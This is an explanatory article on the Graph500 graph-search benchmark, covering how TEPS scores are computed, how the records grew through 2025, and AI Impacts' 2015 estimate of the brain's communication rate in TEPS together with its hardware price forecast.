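# Graph500 graph-traversal records and the comparison of computers with the brain in traversed edges per second

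## What does Graph500 measure, and how is the score computed?

Graph500 is a ranking of supercomputers by how fast they search a very large network of connections. It has come out twice a year since November 2010 and measures speed in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. A billion TEPS is one GTEPS and a trillion is one TTEPS; the leading score in November 2025 was 410 TTEPS. In 2015 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, used the same unit to estimate how much communication goes on inside a human brain and to forecast when computers would match it. That comparison depends on the official definition of a "traversed edge", which is less literal than the name suggests.

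In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (vertices) and a set of links between pairs of them (edges). In a social network, the people are vertices and the friendships are edges. Some vertices have many edges and some have none. A component is a group of vertices that can all be reached from one another by following edges. In Graph500 the edges have no direction, so a link from A to B is also a link from B to A.

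### Why a second ranking

The TOP500, which already ranked supercomputers in 2010, measures how fast they do arithmetic rather than how fast they traverse graphs. TOP500 (2026) still orders machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves an enormous system of linear equations in which nearly every coefficient is non-zero. The result is in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where one operation is, for example, the addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. This kind of problem suits the hardware well because a processor can fetch a block of numbers and do a great deal of arithmetic on it before it needs the next block.

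Searching a graph takes almost no arithmetic. The program reads which vertices are adjacent to the current one and then visits them. They may be anywhere in memory, possibly in another cabinet, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *New standard proposed for supercomputing* (2010), performance depends on how many small, nearly random requests for distant data a machine can keep going at once. Richard Murphy, the Sandia researcher who led the project, said that Linpack did not measure performance for the applications the group needed, and offered Graph500 as a complement to Linpack.

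Graph500 began with a dinner conversation at the Supercomputing 2009 conference, which led to a steering committee of more than 30 people, including representatives of Intel, IBM, AMD, NVIDIA and Oracle. The committee hoped to influence how manufacturers build computers. According to *854.graph500_s*, a description of the test by the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), the developers first made the test to help the US Department of Defense choose machines for work that the TOP500 test did not cover. The problems that Sandia listed as motivation include companies' need to scan 15 billion log entries a day and hospitals' need to work out which records belong to the same patient. Sandia also listed the human cortex, as a network of 25 billion neurons with about 7,000 connections each.

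### Generating and searching the graph

*Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)* (Bader, Berry and colleagues, 2010) gives the rules, which the committee last revised in June 2017. An entrant picks one number, the scale, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of vertices. Scale 26 means 2^26 vertices, or about 67 million, and each increase of one doubles the size of the graph. The graph always has 16 times as many edges as vertices. The largest size class in the specification, scale 42, needs about 1.1 petabytes for its list of edges, so the graph has to be spread over thousands of processors.

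A program then generates the edges at random, but not evenly. It treats the possible edges as cells in a square table, with every vertex listed along the top and again down the side. To place an edge, the generator divides the table into quarters and picks one with probabilities of 0.57, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.05. It then divides that quarter in the same way, and repeats this until a single cell is left. Because the same corner is the most likely choice in every round, a few vertices collect very many edges and a great many get none, which resembles the uneven distribution in real social networks. The generator then shuffles the vertex numbers and the order of the edges, so that connected vertices are not stored next to each other in memory.

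Next, the machine converts this raw list into a data structure of the entrant's choice. The benchmark times this step but reports the time separately and does not count it in the TEPS score.

The search is a breadth-first search (BFS). It starts at one vertex, finds all of that vertex's neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every vertex it can. The output is a tree that records, for each vertex, the "parent" from which the search reached it. The program runs the search from 64 starting vertices, drawn at random from those with at least one edge to another vertex. It must run the searches one at a time and may not carry information over from one to the next. Timing starts just before the program visits the first vertex and stops when the finished tree is in memory.

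After each search, an untimed check tests whether the tree has the properties that any correct tree must have. It can't compare the tree with a stored answer, because the exact graph depends on the random number generator and one graph allows many correct trees. The tree must have no loops and must cover the whole component. Each vertex must be joined to its parent by an edge in the original list and lie exactly one step further from the start than its parent. No edge in that list may join vertices whose distances from the start differ by more than one, because the search would then have missed a shorter route.

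### From search times to a score

For each search, the official formula is

TEPS = m / t

where t is the time in seconds and m is the number of edges in the component that the search covered. Each edge counts once, although it has two ends, and the total includes the few duplicates and self-loops (edges from a vertex to itself) that the generator happens to produce.

Graph500 combines the 64 results using the harmonic mean, which is 64 divided by the sum of the 64 values of 1/TEPS. An ordinary average would overstate the machine's speed. Suppose two searches each cover 100 edges, one in 1 second and the other in 4. Their rates are 100 and 25 edges per second, which average 62.5. But the machine covered 200 edges in 5 seconds, so its overall rate was 40 edges per second, which is the harmonic mean of the two rates.

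Dividing the number of edges in the graph by the score gives the approximate time per search. NVIDIA set the November 2025 record on a scale-41 graph, which has 2.2 trillion vertices and about 35 trillion edges (16 × 2^41). At 410 trillion edges per second, one search takes about 0.086 seconds. The previous leader, Japan's Fugaku, scored 204 trillion edges per second at scale 43 in the June 2025 Graph500 list. Its graph was four times as large, with about 141 trillion edges, so a search took about 0.69 seconds. Building that graph took 6,788 seconds, nearly two hours.

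These calculations treat all the edges as part of one connected component. This is very nearly true of Graph500 graphs, although a large share of the vertices have no edges.

### Edges that count without inspection

Entrants may use any search method that produces a correct tree. In 2012 Scott Beamer, Krste Asanović and David Patterson, of the University of California, Berkeley, published a method that skips most of the edges. Beamer (2016) explains in *Understanding and Improving Graph Algorithm Performance* why a search can skip them and measures how much work this avoids.

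The conventional method works from the top down. The vertices that the search has just reached are called the frontier. At each step, the program checks every neighbour of every frontier vertex and adds the new ones to the tree. This is efficient at first, but Graph500 graphs are only a few steps across, and by the middle of the search most checks lead to vertices already in the tree.

Direction-optimising search reverses the procedure at that point. The program goes through the vertices it has not yet visited and checks the neighbours of each until it finds one in the frontier. That neighbour becomes the parent, and the program can skip the vertex's remaining edges, since one parent is enough.

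An example graph has six vertices, A to F, and 12 edges. B, C and D are connected to one another, and A, E and F are each connected to B, C and D. A top-down search from A makes three checks and finds B, C and D. Each of those has five neighbours, so the next step takes 15 checks, of which only two find a new vertex (E and F). The last step makes six checks from E and F and finds nothing new. The search makes 24 checks in total because it checks every edge from both ends.

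Suppose the program switches after the first step. It still needs three checks to find B, C and D. It then checks the first neighbour on E's list, finds it in the frontier, and moves on to F, where the same thing happens. The search ends after five checks without examining seven of the 12 edges, but m in the formula is 12 whether or not the program switches.

Working from the bottom up has a cost, because the program also makes useless checks on vertices that are still too far away or that belong to another component. It pays only while the frontier is large. Beamer's program therefore starts from the top down, and switches as soon as

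m_f > m_u / α

where m_f is the number of edges to check from the frontier and m_u the number to check from unvisited vertices. It switches back when the frontier is shrinking and holds fewer than n/β of the graph's n vertices. After some tuning Beamer set α to 15 and β to 18, and found that the exact values mattered little.

To measure what the method saves, Beamer ran three programs on a 16-core Intel server, using a graph of the Graph500 type with 134 million vertices and 2.1 billion edges. The second program in the table is a top-down search with a record of visited vertices small enough to stay largely in the processor's fast cache memory. Beamer measured the times and the numbers of checks, and the last two columns are calculated from them by division.

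| Search method | Time (seconds) | Edge checks (millions) | Score by the official formula (GTEPS) | Checks per second (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 3.96 | 4,223 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| Top-down with compact record | 2.26 | 4,223 | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Direction-optimising | 0.42 | 184 | 4.98 | 0.43 |

Direction-optimising search needed 23 times fewer checks than top-down search, so it skipped about 96% of them. The share of edges it never inspected is slightly different, because a top-down search checks each edge twice. That share was at least 91%, even if none of the 184 million checks repeated an edge. Search time fell by less, a factor of 5.3 against the better of the two top-down programs, because stopping early makes memory access more scattered and each remaining check slower.

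The last two columns show that the new method is more than five times as fast as its nearest rival by the official formula, but checks edges at less than a quarter of the rate. Beamer calls the official figure "somewhat artificial" for this reason, but notes as a precedent that people who multiply matrices by a shortcut often report their speed as if they had done all the arithmetic of the ordinary method. The official formula seems right for a ranking. The graph fixes m, so at a given scale a higher score can only mean a shorter search, whereas a count of actual checks would penalise the better program. Adding edges to a graph could in principle inflate the score, since it raises m faster than it raises the work, but the rule of 16 edges per vertex prevents this. A score of 410 TTEPS does not, however, mean 410 trillion inspections per second, which matters when comparing a computer with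 a brain.

An early version of the method, running on a single four-processor server, ranked 17th in November 2011, ahead of clusters with more than 150 processors. Most of the top finishers in the following rounds adopted the method.

A common mistake, according to Beamer, is to count each undirected edge twice, which doubles the score. NVIDIA's account of its record contains an example. NVIDIA supposes that everyone on Earth has 150 friends, counts 1.2 trillion edges, and concludes that the cluster could search them all in about three milliseconds. If the friendships are mutual, Graph500 would count 0.6 trillion edges, and the search would take half as long. The record itself is unaffected, because the specification prescribes its 35 trillion edges for scale 41.

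### The shortest-path test

Graph500 has a second test, single-source shortest path (SSSP). R&D World's *Graph500 adds new measurement of supercomputing performance* (2012) reported that the committee announced it at a conference in Hamburg in June 2012. However, Graph500's index of results has separate SSSP lists only from November 2017.

In this test every edge has a random length between 0 and 1, and the program must find the shortest route from the starting vertex to all the others. It cannot settle for the first visited neighbour it finds, as it can in a breadth-first search, because another neighbour may offer a shorter route, even one with more edges. It has to return the distances as well as the tree. Storing the lengths increases the edge list at scale 42 from 844 to 1,407 terabytes in the most compact format. The formula for the score is the same as in the BFS test, but an entrant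 may use a graph of a different scale. "TEPS" without further comment nearly always means the BFS score.

### Who enters

Participation in Graph500 is voluntary. According to HPCwire's *Graph 500 Takes Aim at a New Kind of HPC* (2010), the organisers collected results for the first list from interested organisations, and they still work that way. Sandia conceded in its announcement that some manufacturers might not take part for fear of doing poorly. Most entrants own or built the machine, and they often work with specialists in graph software. RIKEN (2025), the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku, credits its result to a joint group with the Institute of Science Tokyo, Fixstars, NTT and Fujitsu. NVIDIA submitted its own entry, using a cluster in a commercial data centre belonging to CoreWeave.

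Entrants also decide how much of a machine to use. Argonne National Laboratory topped the first list with 8,192 of the 40,960 nodes of its Intrepid computer, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF's Intrepid Ranked 1 Graph 500 List*. A Graph500 score is therefore only the best result that someone has achieved and submitted, and a fast machine may be missing from the list if it lacks a good graph program or an interested owner. The ranking rule has changed once, in November 2011, when Graph500 switched from ranking by graph size to ranking by TEPS.

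Old results stay on the list. Graph 500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), the companion ranking by energy efficiency, still shows a Graph500 rank for Todi, a Swiss machine from the early 2010s. Because the lower part of the list includes such old results, it is a poor guide to what present-day computers can do.

SPEC (2026) included a small version of Graph500 for ordinary processors in CPU 2026, a suite of 52 benchmarks released in May 2026. This version runs the usual 64 breadth-first searches at scale 26, on a graph about 33,000 times smaller than the one used for the 410 TTEPS record. Instead of SSSP, it computes the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a piece of the New York City road network.

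## How fast have the records grown, and how does that compare with FLOPS?

The top Graph500 score rose about 58,000-fold between November 2010 and November 2025, while the top score on HPL, which measures FLOPS, rose about 700-fold. Graph500 gained its whole lead in the first two years. Since November 2012, the top HPL score has grown about four times as much as the top Graph500 score.

The table shows the leader of each selected breadth-first search list next to the machine that led the TOP500 at the time. HPL scores are in PFLOPS; one PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS, or 10^15 operations per second.

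| List | Graph500 leader | Scale | GTEPS | TOP500 leader | HPL (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2010 | Intrepid (US) | 36 | 7.09 | Tianhe-1A | 2.57 |
| June 2011 | Intrepid | 38 | 18.5 | K computer | 8.16 |
| Nov 2012 | Sequoia (US) | 40 | 15,363 | Titan | 17.6 |
| June 2014 | K computer (Japan) | 40 | 17,977 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 |
| Nov 2014 | Sequoia | 41 | 23,751 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 |
| July 2015 | K computer | 40 | 31,302 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 |
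| Nov 2019 | Sunway TaihuLight (China) | 40 | 23,756 | Summit | 148.6 |
| June 2020 | Fugaku (Japan) | 40 | 70,980 | Fugaku | 415.5 |
| June 2021 | Fugaku | 41 | 102,955 | Fugaku | 442.0 |
| June 2025 | Fugaku | 43 | 204,068 | El Capitan | 1,742 |
| Nov 2025 | eos-dfw (US) | 41 | 410,000 | El Capitan | 1,809 |
| June 2026 | eos-dfw | not given | not given | LineShine | 2,198 |

Eos-dfw is the CoreWeave cluster in Dallas that NVIDIA used for its record. The ranking for June 2026, the latest list in the table, comes from *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of supercomputer rankings by Japan's science ministry (MEXT) that gives no scores. LineShine, a new Chinese machine in Shenzhen, came second and Fugaku third, so LineShine presumably scored more than Fugaku's 204 TTEPS.

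Two of the earlier rows need explanation. In June 2011 the ranking still went by graph size, so Intrepid kept first place even though Moscow State University's Lomonosov scored 43.4 GTEPS on Graph500's list, with a graph half as large. Sources also give two different scores for the K computer in 2015. Tokyo Tech (2015) announced 38,621 GTEPS and RIKEN (2018) repeated that figure, but Graph500's list and RIKEN (2021) give 31,302. The reason for the difference is unclear.

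The top listed score has also fallen. RIKEN switched off the K computer in August 2019, and its result left the list. That put Sunway TaihuLight, the runner-up since 2016, in first place with a score 24% lower. Graph500 keeps many old results, but the K computer and two large American machines, Sequoia and Mira, are missing from its June 2025 list.

The shortest-path test (SSSP) has too little competition to give a useful trend. For example, a MacBook Pro ranks 29th on one of Graph500's SSSP lists.

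### Growth by period

The choice of dates decides which of the two tests appears to have grown faster.

| Period | Growth in top Graph500 score | Growth in top HPL score |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2010 to Nov 2012 | 2,168-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Nov 2012 to Nov 2025 | 27-fold | 103-fold |
| Nov 2014 to Nov 2019 | none | 4.4-fold |
| June 2020 to June 2025 | 2.9-fold | 4.2-fold |
| June 2020 to Nov 2025 | 5.8-fold | 4.4-fold |

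Graph500 entrants had easy gains to make in the first two years. Intrepid had used only a fifth of its nodes (units with their own processors and memory) for the first list, and nobody had yet published direction-optimising search. Sequoia, an IBM Blue Gene/Q machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was about 36 times as fast as Intrepid on HPL. The remaining factor of about 60 in the Graph500 speedup must have come from using more of the machine, a better network and better programs. HPL entrants had no such easy gains left in 2010, because they had been tuning for that benchmark since 1993.

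Much of this growth could happen only once, because it came from skipping most of the edges and using all of a machine's nodes. At the pace of 2010 to 2012, the record would have reached 410 TTEPS before the end of 2013, but it took 12 years longer.

From November 2012 to November 2025, the top Graph500 score grew by about 29% a year and doubled every 2.7 years. The top HPL score grew by 43% a year and doubled every 1.9 years. The Graph500 record barely rose for years during this period. TaihuLight's winning score in 2019 was almost the same as Sequoia's score five years earlier. Georgia Tech's *17th Graph500 List Announced* (2018) noted that the top of the list had changed little in several years.

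The Graph500 and HPL records have grown nearly equally since 2020, but that result depends on a single entry and does not reflect a steady trend. In June 2025, Graph500's growth since 2020 was well behind HPL's. Five months later it was somewhat ahead, because NVIDIA had submitted a run that doubled the Graph500 record.

### How much of the growth was software?

Dividing a score by the number of nodes shows roughly whether a gain came from a larger machine or a better program. Sequoia's last improvement came almost entirely from adding nodes. According to Tokyo Tech's *スーパーコンピュータ「京」が Graph500 で世界第１位を獲得* (2014), which announced the K computer's first win, Sequoia scored 16,599 GTEPS on 65,536 nodes in June 2014. In Graph500's next list, it scored 43% more (23,751 GTEPS) with 50% more nodes (98,304).

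The K computer improved mainly through software. It ranked fourth in November 2013 and first seven months later. Tokyo Tech credits this rise to a group around Koji Ueno, then a doctoral student. Between November 2014 and 2015, its listed score rose by another 60% on the same 82,944 nodes.

Fugaku, its successor, held first place for 11 lists in a row, from June 2020 to June 2025. Its score almost tripled in that time, but the runs did not all use the same number of nodes. The first run used 92,160 nodes, while the run RIKEN described in 2021 used the entire machine.

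| Fugaku result | Nodes | Scale | GTEPS | GTEPS per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 92,160 | 40 | 70,980 | 0.77 |
| June 2021 | 158,976 | 41 | 102,955 | 0.65 |
| June 2025 | 152,064 | 43 | 204,068 | 1.34 |

The rise from 71 to 103 TTEPS came from adding nodes, although each node traversed fewer edges per second than before. This is normal when a machine grows, since a larger share of the messages has to travel further. The later rise, to 204 TTEPS, used slightly fewer nodes. It must therefore be due almost entirely to the program and the way the team ran it, including the choice of a graph four times as large, which gives each node more work between exchanges of data. A certificate from Graph500 (2022) still lists the score as 102,955 GTEPS in November of that year, when Fugaku was more than two years old.

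Machines that use NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) designed mainly for AI, show the same effect. The June 2025 list has four such entries, and the November record is a fifth. The chip counts in the table are the number of nodes multiplied by four or eight chips per node.

| Entry | H100 chips | Scale | GTEPS | GTEPS per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 ACC (Spain) | 4,480 | 35 | 15,737 | 3.5 |
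| TSUBAME4.0 (Japan) | 512 | 31 | 5,362 | 10 |
| EOS (NVIDIA) | 3,328 | 38 | 39,085 | 12 |
| eos-dfw, June 2025 | 4,096 | 40 | 126,815 | 31 |
| eos-dfw, November 2025 | 8,192 | 41 | 410,000 | 50 |

The best result per chip is 14 times the worst. Some of this gap comes from differences in networks, memory and graph size, and some from the programs. EOS ran cuGraph, NVIDIA's general-purpose library for graph problems, whereas eos-dfw ran a program written for the purpose. The two eos-dfw runs make the cleanest comparison because the graph and the number of chips both doubled, so each chip still held about 268 million vertices. Performance per chip rose 62% in the larger run, although it normally falls as a cluster grows.

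### The 410 TTEPS run

The November 2025 program changed how the chips communicate. In a search that covers many nodes, a processor constantly finds edges that lead to vertices stored on other nodes. Fetching the data about those vertices clogs the network, so programs usually send active messages instead. An active message is a small packet of instructions for what the receiving node should do with data it already holds. In a breadth-first search, the message might be "vertex 12 is a neighbour of vertex 7; if 12 is still unvisited, record 7 as its parent". The sender can bundle many of these messages into one large packet.

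Until then, according to NVIDIA, active messaging ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), even in machines with GPUs. A CPU can prepare messages in only a few hundred threads (streams of instructions that run side by side), which limits how fast messages leave the node. NVIDIA wrote a system that runs active messaging entirely on GPUs. It uses NVSHMEM, a programming interface for exchanging data between GPUs, and InfiniBand GPUDirect Async, which lets a GPU send commands directly to the network card. Hundreds of thousands of GPU threads can then send messages at once. The receiving GPU also processes the messages, and its memory is much faster than a CPU's.

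NVIDIA says its system delivers three times the performance per dollar of another top-ten entry, which used about 9,000 nodes compared with NVIDIA's 1,024. It gives no prices, and the node counts alone are a poor basis for comparison because each NVIDIA node contains eight GPUs.

### Traversal speed relative to arithmetic

HPL is not a good guide to Graph500 performance, because the ratio of the two scores varies by a factor of more than 100 across machines. The table uses each machine's Graph500 result from the lists above and its HPL result from the TOP500.

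| Machine | GTEPS | HPL (TFLOPS) | GTEPS per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer | 31,302 | 10,510 | 2.98 |
| Sequoia | 23,751 | 17,173 | 1.38 |
| Fugaku | 204,068 | 442,010 | 0.46 |
| EOS | 39,085 | 121,400 | 0.32 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 23,756 | 93,015 | 0.26 |
| Aurora (US) | 69,373 | 1,012,000 | 0.069 |
| Frontier (US) | 29,655 | 1,353,000 | 0.022 |

Aurora's ratio is a little too low, because its Graph500 run used 8,192 of its 10,624 nodes. Correcting for this would raise it to at most 0.09.

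The network explains part of the spread. Sequoia had 98,304 fairly slow nodes, each with its own connections to a network IBM designed for the machine. Frontier has fewer than a tenth as many nodes, but each does roughly 800 times as much arithmetic. Its network connections have not improved nearly as much, and a Frontier node traverses only about 13 times as many edges per second as a Sequoia node.

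Memory also matters, and a third benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), gives some idea of how much. It solves a system of linear equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. It does very little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed limits the result. Fugaku achieves 3.6% of its HPL score on HPCG, Frontier 1.0% and Aurora 0.6%. Relative to HPL, Fugaku's advantage over Aurora on HPCG is about 6.5-fold, close to its advantage in GTEPS per TFLOPS. Its advantage over Frontier, however, is 3.5-fold on HPCG and 21-fold on Graph500, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

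Software probably accounts for the rest. RIKEN and its partners published their program for the K computer as open source in 2018, and others have since adapted the group's work. The entries for both Aurora and Frontier list a "Fugaku derivative" as their program. Fugaku has no GPUs, while Frontier gets nearly all its arithmetic speed from them. If the adapted program leaves the GPUs idle, they contribute to Frontier's HPL score but not to its Graph500 score. Summit's entry is labelled "CPU-only", although Summit also relied on GPUs for its HPL record.

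The record cluster suggests that GPU machines need not have low ratios of TEPS to FLOPS. If its chips did as well on HPL as those in EOS, the cluster would score about 300 PFLOPS. Its ratio would then be 1.4 GTEPS per TFLOPS, the same as that of Sequoia, a 2012 machine without GPUs.

### HPCG as a third trend

HPCG results go back to June 2014, when Tianhe-2 led with 0.58 PFLOPS (HPCG, 2014). By November 2025 the best result was El Capitan's 17.41 PFLOPS (TOP500, *November 2025*, 2025). Over that period, the top score grew 30-fold on HPCG and 23-fold on Graph500, which both depend on moving data, compared with 53-fold on HPL, which tests arithmetic.

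The HPCG and Graph500 records have since grown at different rates. Fugaku led both rankings for ten lists in a row up to November 2024, according to Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in HPCG and Graph500 rankings* (2024). El Capitan, with four times Fugaku's HPL score, beat its HPCG result by only 9%. LineShine raised the HPCG record to 22.00 PFLOPS in June 2026, only 37% above Fugaku's result, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The Graph500 record quadrupled between June 2021 and November 2025.

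HPCG is a more regular problem than a graph search. Its data sit in a predictable order, and nodes exchange them mainly with a few fixed neighbours, so memory speed soon limits a good program. In a breadth-first search, programmers have more waste to remove, such as needless edge checks and badly organised messages. The recent growth in Graph500 scores therefore owes more to better programming than the growth in either of the other two does.

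### Machines without an entry

Some supercomputer owners have withheld Graph500 results from the beginning. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tougher rating system evaluates nine supercomputer capabilities* (2010) reported that some owners of machines with very high Linpack rankings had run the benchmark but decided not to submit. The first list had eight entries, two of them from the same Intel machine.

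Graph500's coverage still has large gaps. Six of the ten fastest machines on the June 2025 TOP500 are missing from the upper part of that month's Graph500 list: El Capitan, JUPITER Booster, Eagle, HPC6, Alps and Leonardo. A seventh, Finland's LUMI, is listed only for its section without GPUs. Tianhe-2, which led the TOP500 from 2013 to 2015, ran the benchmark on about half its nodes and scored less than a tenth as much as Sequoia. New results are also rare. Graph500's efficiency ranking shows that the machine in 20th place in June 2025 had slipped only one place by November.

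The ratio of GTEPS to TFLOPS varies too much between machines to estimate the missing Graph500 scores from HPL scores. El Capitan would score about 40 TTEPS at Frontier's ratio, roughly a tenth of the record, but about 835 TTEPS at Fugaku's, twice the record. The list also lacks the largest AI training clusters, some of which have more than 100,000 GPUs, over ten times as many as the cluster that holds the record.

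A trend line through the top scores is therefore a lower bound on what each year's hardware could do, and the gap has varied. A jump may come from a faster computer, a better program for an old one, or more chips of the same type. The jump from 204 to 410 TTEPS used H100 chips, which had been on sale since 2022. NVIDIA used twice as many as in its June 2025 entry and traversed 62% more edges per second with each.

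## How did AI Impacts estimate the brain in TEPS, and how has its forecast fared?

AI Impacts estimated in May 2015 that the human brain performs between 18 and 640 trillion TEPS. Sequoia, the Graph500 leader at the time, had already passed the low end, and NVIDIA's 2025 record reached 64% of the high end. AI Impacts also forecast that the price of hardware with the brain's TEPS would reach $100 an hour sometime between 2022 and 2029. Even the low end costs well over $100 an hour on NVIDIA's record cluster.

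### Why AI Impacts counted signals

A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre called an axon, which meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) argues that moving these signals, rather than computing with them, may be what limits a brain.

Part of the case comes from computers, which need more connections per processor for fast communication as they grow. The brain is a very large computer by this standard. AI Impacts estimated that it uses at least 10% of its energy on communication, and noted that axons also seem to make up much of its mass. The brain probably would not have evolved to devote so many resources to communication if extra communication were of little use. AI Impacts conceded that a computer as capable as a brain might have a different bottleneck, because its architecture could be different.

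The other reason to count spikes is practical. Nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations, so any count of its "operations" is partly guesswork. But spikes carry most long-distance signals in the brain, and researchers can estimate their number. A spike count would also be fairly independent of the existing estimates of the brain's computing power, by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

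A brain can't run the Graph500 benchmark. AI Impacts instead treated neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, and counted one traversed edge each time a spike arrives at a synapse (a synaptic event). The next section takes up whether the two are really alike. The calculation is a single multiplication:

brain TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

= (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2)

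= 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14

AI Impacts interpreted the result as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate a brain down to its individual connections and spikes.

The high end is 36 times the low end. The firing rate contributes a factor of 20 to this range and the number of synapses a factor of only 1.8.

### Where the two inputs come from

The synapse count starts from the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives it 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in total. AI Impacts found no convincing figures for synapse density in the rest of the brain, so it scaled up this total using the neocortex's share of the brain's volume (about 80%) and energy use (44%). The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if they are spread in proportion to volume, and about 2.3 times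 as many if they are spread in proportion to energy use.

The narrow range therefore reflects only uncertainty about the scaling. Textbook figures for the cerebral cortex run from 0.6 to 2.4 × 10^14 synapses. Applied to these figures, the same method would give 0.8 to 5.5 × 10^14 for the whole brain, a sevenfold range.

The firing rate rests mainly on an energy budget that the neuroscientist Peter Lennie published in 2003. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) goes through the steps:

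- The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules per minute of ATP, the substance that fuels cells.
- About half of this powers the pumps that keep charged particles in balance across cell membranes.
- Cells at rest need most of the pumps' share, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 molecules per minute for spikes.
- A spike costs about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, and the cortex has 19 billion neurons.

Dividing the energy left for spikes by the energy used per spike, the number of neurons and 60 seconds gives 0.16 spikes per second for an average neuron.

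Lennie estimated the energy used per spike by scaling up from rats, a step in which AI Impacts had little confidence. Other researchers think that spikes use a much larger share of the cortex's energy than the roughly 11% in this estimate. But even if spikes used all of it, the estimated firing rate would rise only about eightfold, to 1.3 spikes per second.

To get from the cortex to the whole brain, AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* assumes that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. Since the neocortex uses less energy than its volume would suggest, the rest of the brain must fire faster. The average for the whole brain is then 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or 0.29 spikes per second. A high guess of one spike per second for the cortex gives 1.8 for the whole brain. AI Impacts widened these figures to a range of 0.1 to 2.

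As a check, AI Impacts looked at recordings from the visual cortex, where neurons averaged 3–4 spikes per second in cats and 14–18 in macaques. Electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons, which may be 90% of the total, so AI Impacts divided these rates by ten and got 0.3 to 1.8 spikes per second. Without this correction, a rate of 4 spikes per second would put the brain at 720 TTEPS or more, well above NVIDIA's record.

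The calculation also needs the average rate per synapse, but these methods estimate the average rate per neuron. Grace (2015), announcing the estimate for AI Impacts in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, explained that the rate per synapse had been too hard to find. If neurons that fire more often have more synapses, the estimate is too low.

The high end, however, seems to count the high energy use outside the neocortex twice, first as evidence of extra synapses and then as evidence of faster firing. If a synaptic event uses about the same energy everywhere in the brain, the neocortex, which uses 44% of the brain's energy, should also have 44% of its synaptic events. At one spike per second, the neocortex has 140 trillion events per second, which implies about 320 trillion for the whole brain, half of AI Impacts' high end. Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second implies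 about 51 trillion.

Later work has not narrowed the range. A 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. It assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10 to 1,000 trillion synaptic events per second. Its highest synapse count was triple that of AI Impacts and its highest firing rate was half, but the middle of the range hardly moved. More recent research on metabolism, described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025), also links the limits on neural firing to a tight energy budget, which supports Lennie's general approach but not his particular figure.

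### When did computers reach brain parity?

A computer reaches brain parity when its TEPS score equals the estimated number of synaptic events per second in a brain. In June 2014, the K computer scored 17.98 TTEPS, just below the low end of AI Impacts' estimate. Sequoia passed the low end that November with 23.8 TTEPS, six months before AI Impacts published the estimate.

The geometric mean of the range is the square root of 18 × 640, or about 107 TTEPS. It suits a range this wide better than the ordinary mean, which would lie close to the high end. Fugaku came within about 4% of the geometric mean in November 2020 and passed it in 2023, when Graph 500 listed Fugaku at 138.9 TTEPS.

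The high end of the estimate, 640 TTEPS, is 1.6 times NVIDIA's record of 410 TTEPS. If the record kept growing at its average pace since 2012, about 29% a year, it would reach that level in the second half of 2027. It could also get there sooner without any new technology. At 50 GTEPS per chip, as in the record run, 640 TTEPS would take about 12,800 H100s, and some AI clusters are several times that size. A large enough cluster could reach 640 TTEPS even if performance per chip fell considerably.

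Press coverage in 2015 was less careful about the range. Grace wrote that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer. The headline from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, was "Estimate: Human Brain 30 Times Faster than Best Supercomputers". The 30 is the high end of the estimate divided by Sequoia's score, rounded up from 27. The low end was three quarters of Sequoia's score, and the geometric mean of the two ends was about 4.5 times it.

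### The price forecast

AI Impacts considered price as well as speed, because a computer that matches a brain won't replace many workers if it costs far more than they do. *The cost of TEPS* covers the five of the top eight Graph500 machines for which AI Impacts could find a purchase price. It spreads each price over five years and adds electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, but leaves out staff, buildings and software.

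Sequoia cost about $250 million, or $5,704 an hour over five years, plus $394 an hour for electricity. Dividing the hourly total by Sequoia's 23,751 GTEPS gives $0.26 per GTEPS-hour (one GTEPS for one hour). Mira appeared cheaper, at $0.09, but its price was an unsourced projection from before it was built. At Sequoia's rate, the brain's 18 to 640 TTEPS would cost roughly $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

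Graph500 was too young in 2015 to show how fast TEPS were getting cheaper, so AI Impacts used the price of FLOPS instead. The top eight machines all scored about 1–2 GTEPS per TFLOPS, with a median of 1.9. AI Impacts took this ratio to be roughly constant. FLOPS had become ten times cheaper every four years for a quarter of a century, and TEPS would then do the same. The time until a brain costs $100 an hour is

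years = 4 × log10(hourly price / $100)

which gives 6.7 years for the low end and 12.9 for the high end. AI Impacts' summary gave this as seven to fourteen years, or 2022 to 2029. Grace called the growth rate a "fairly wild guess". By comparison, Moravec's estimate implied that human-equivalent hardware had already fallen to $100 an hour, and Kurzweil's that it would do so in about four years.

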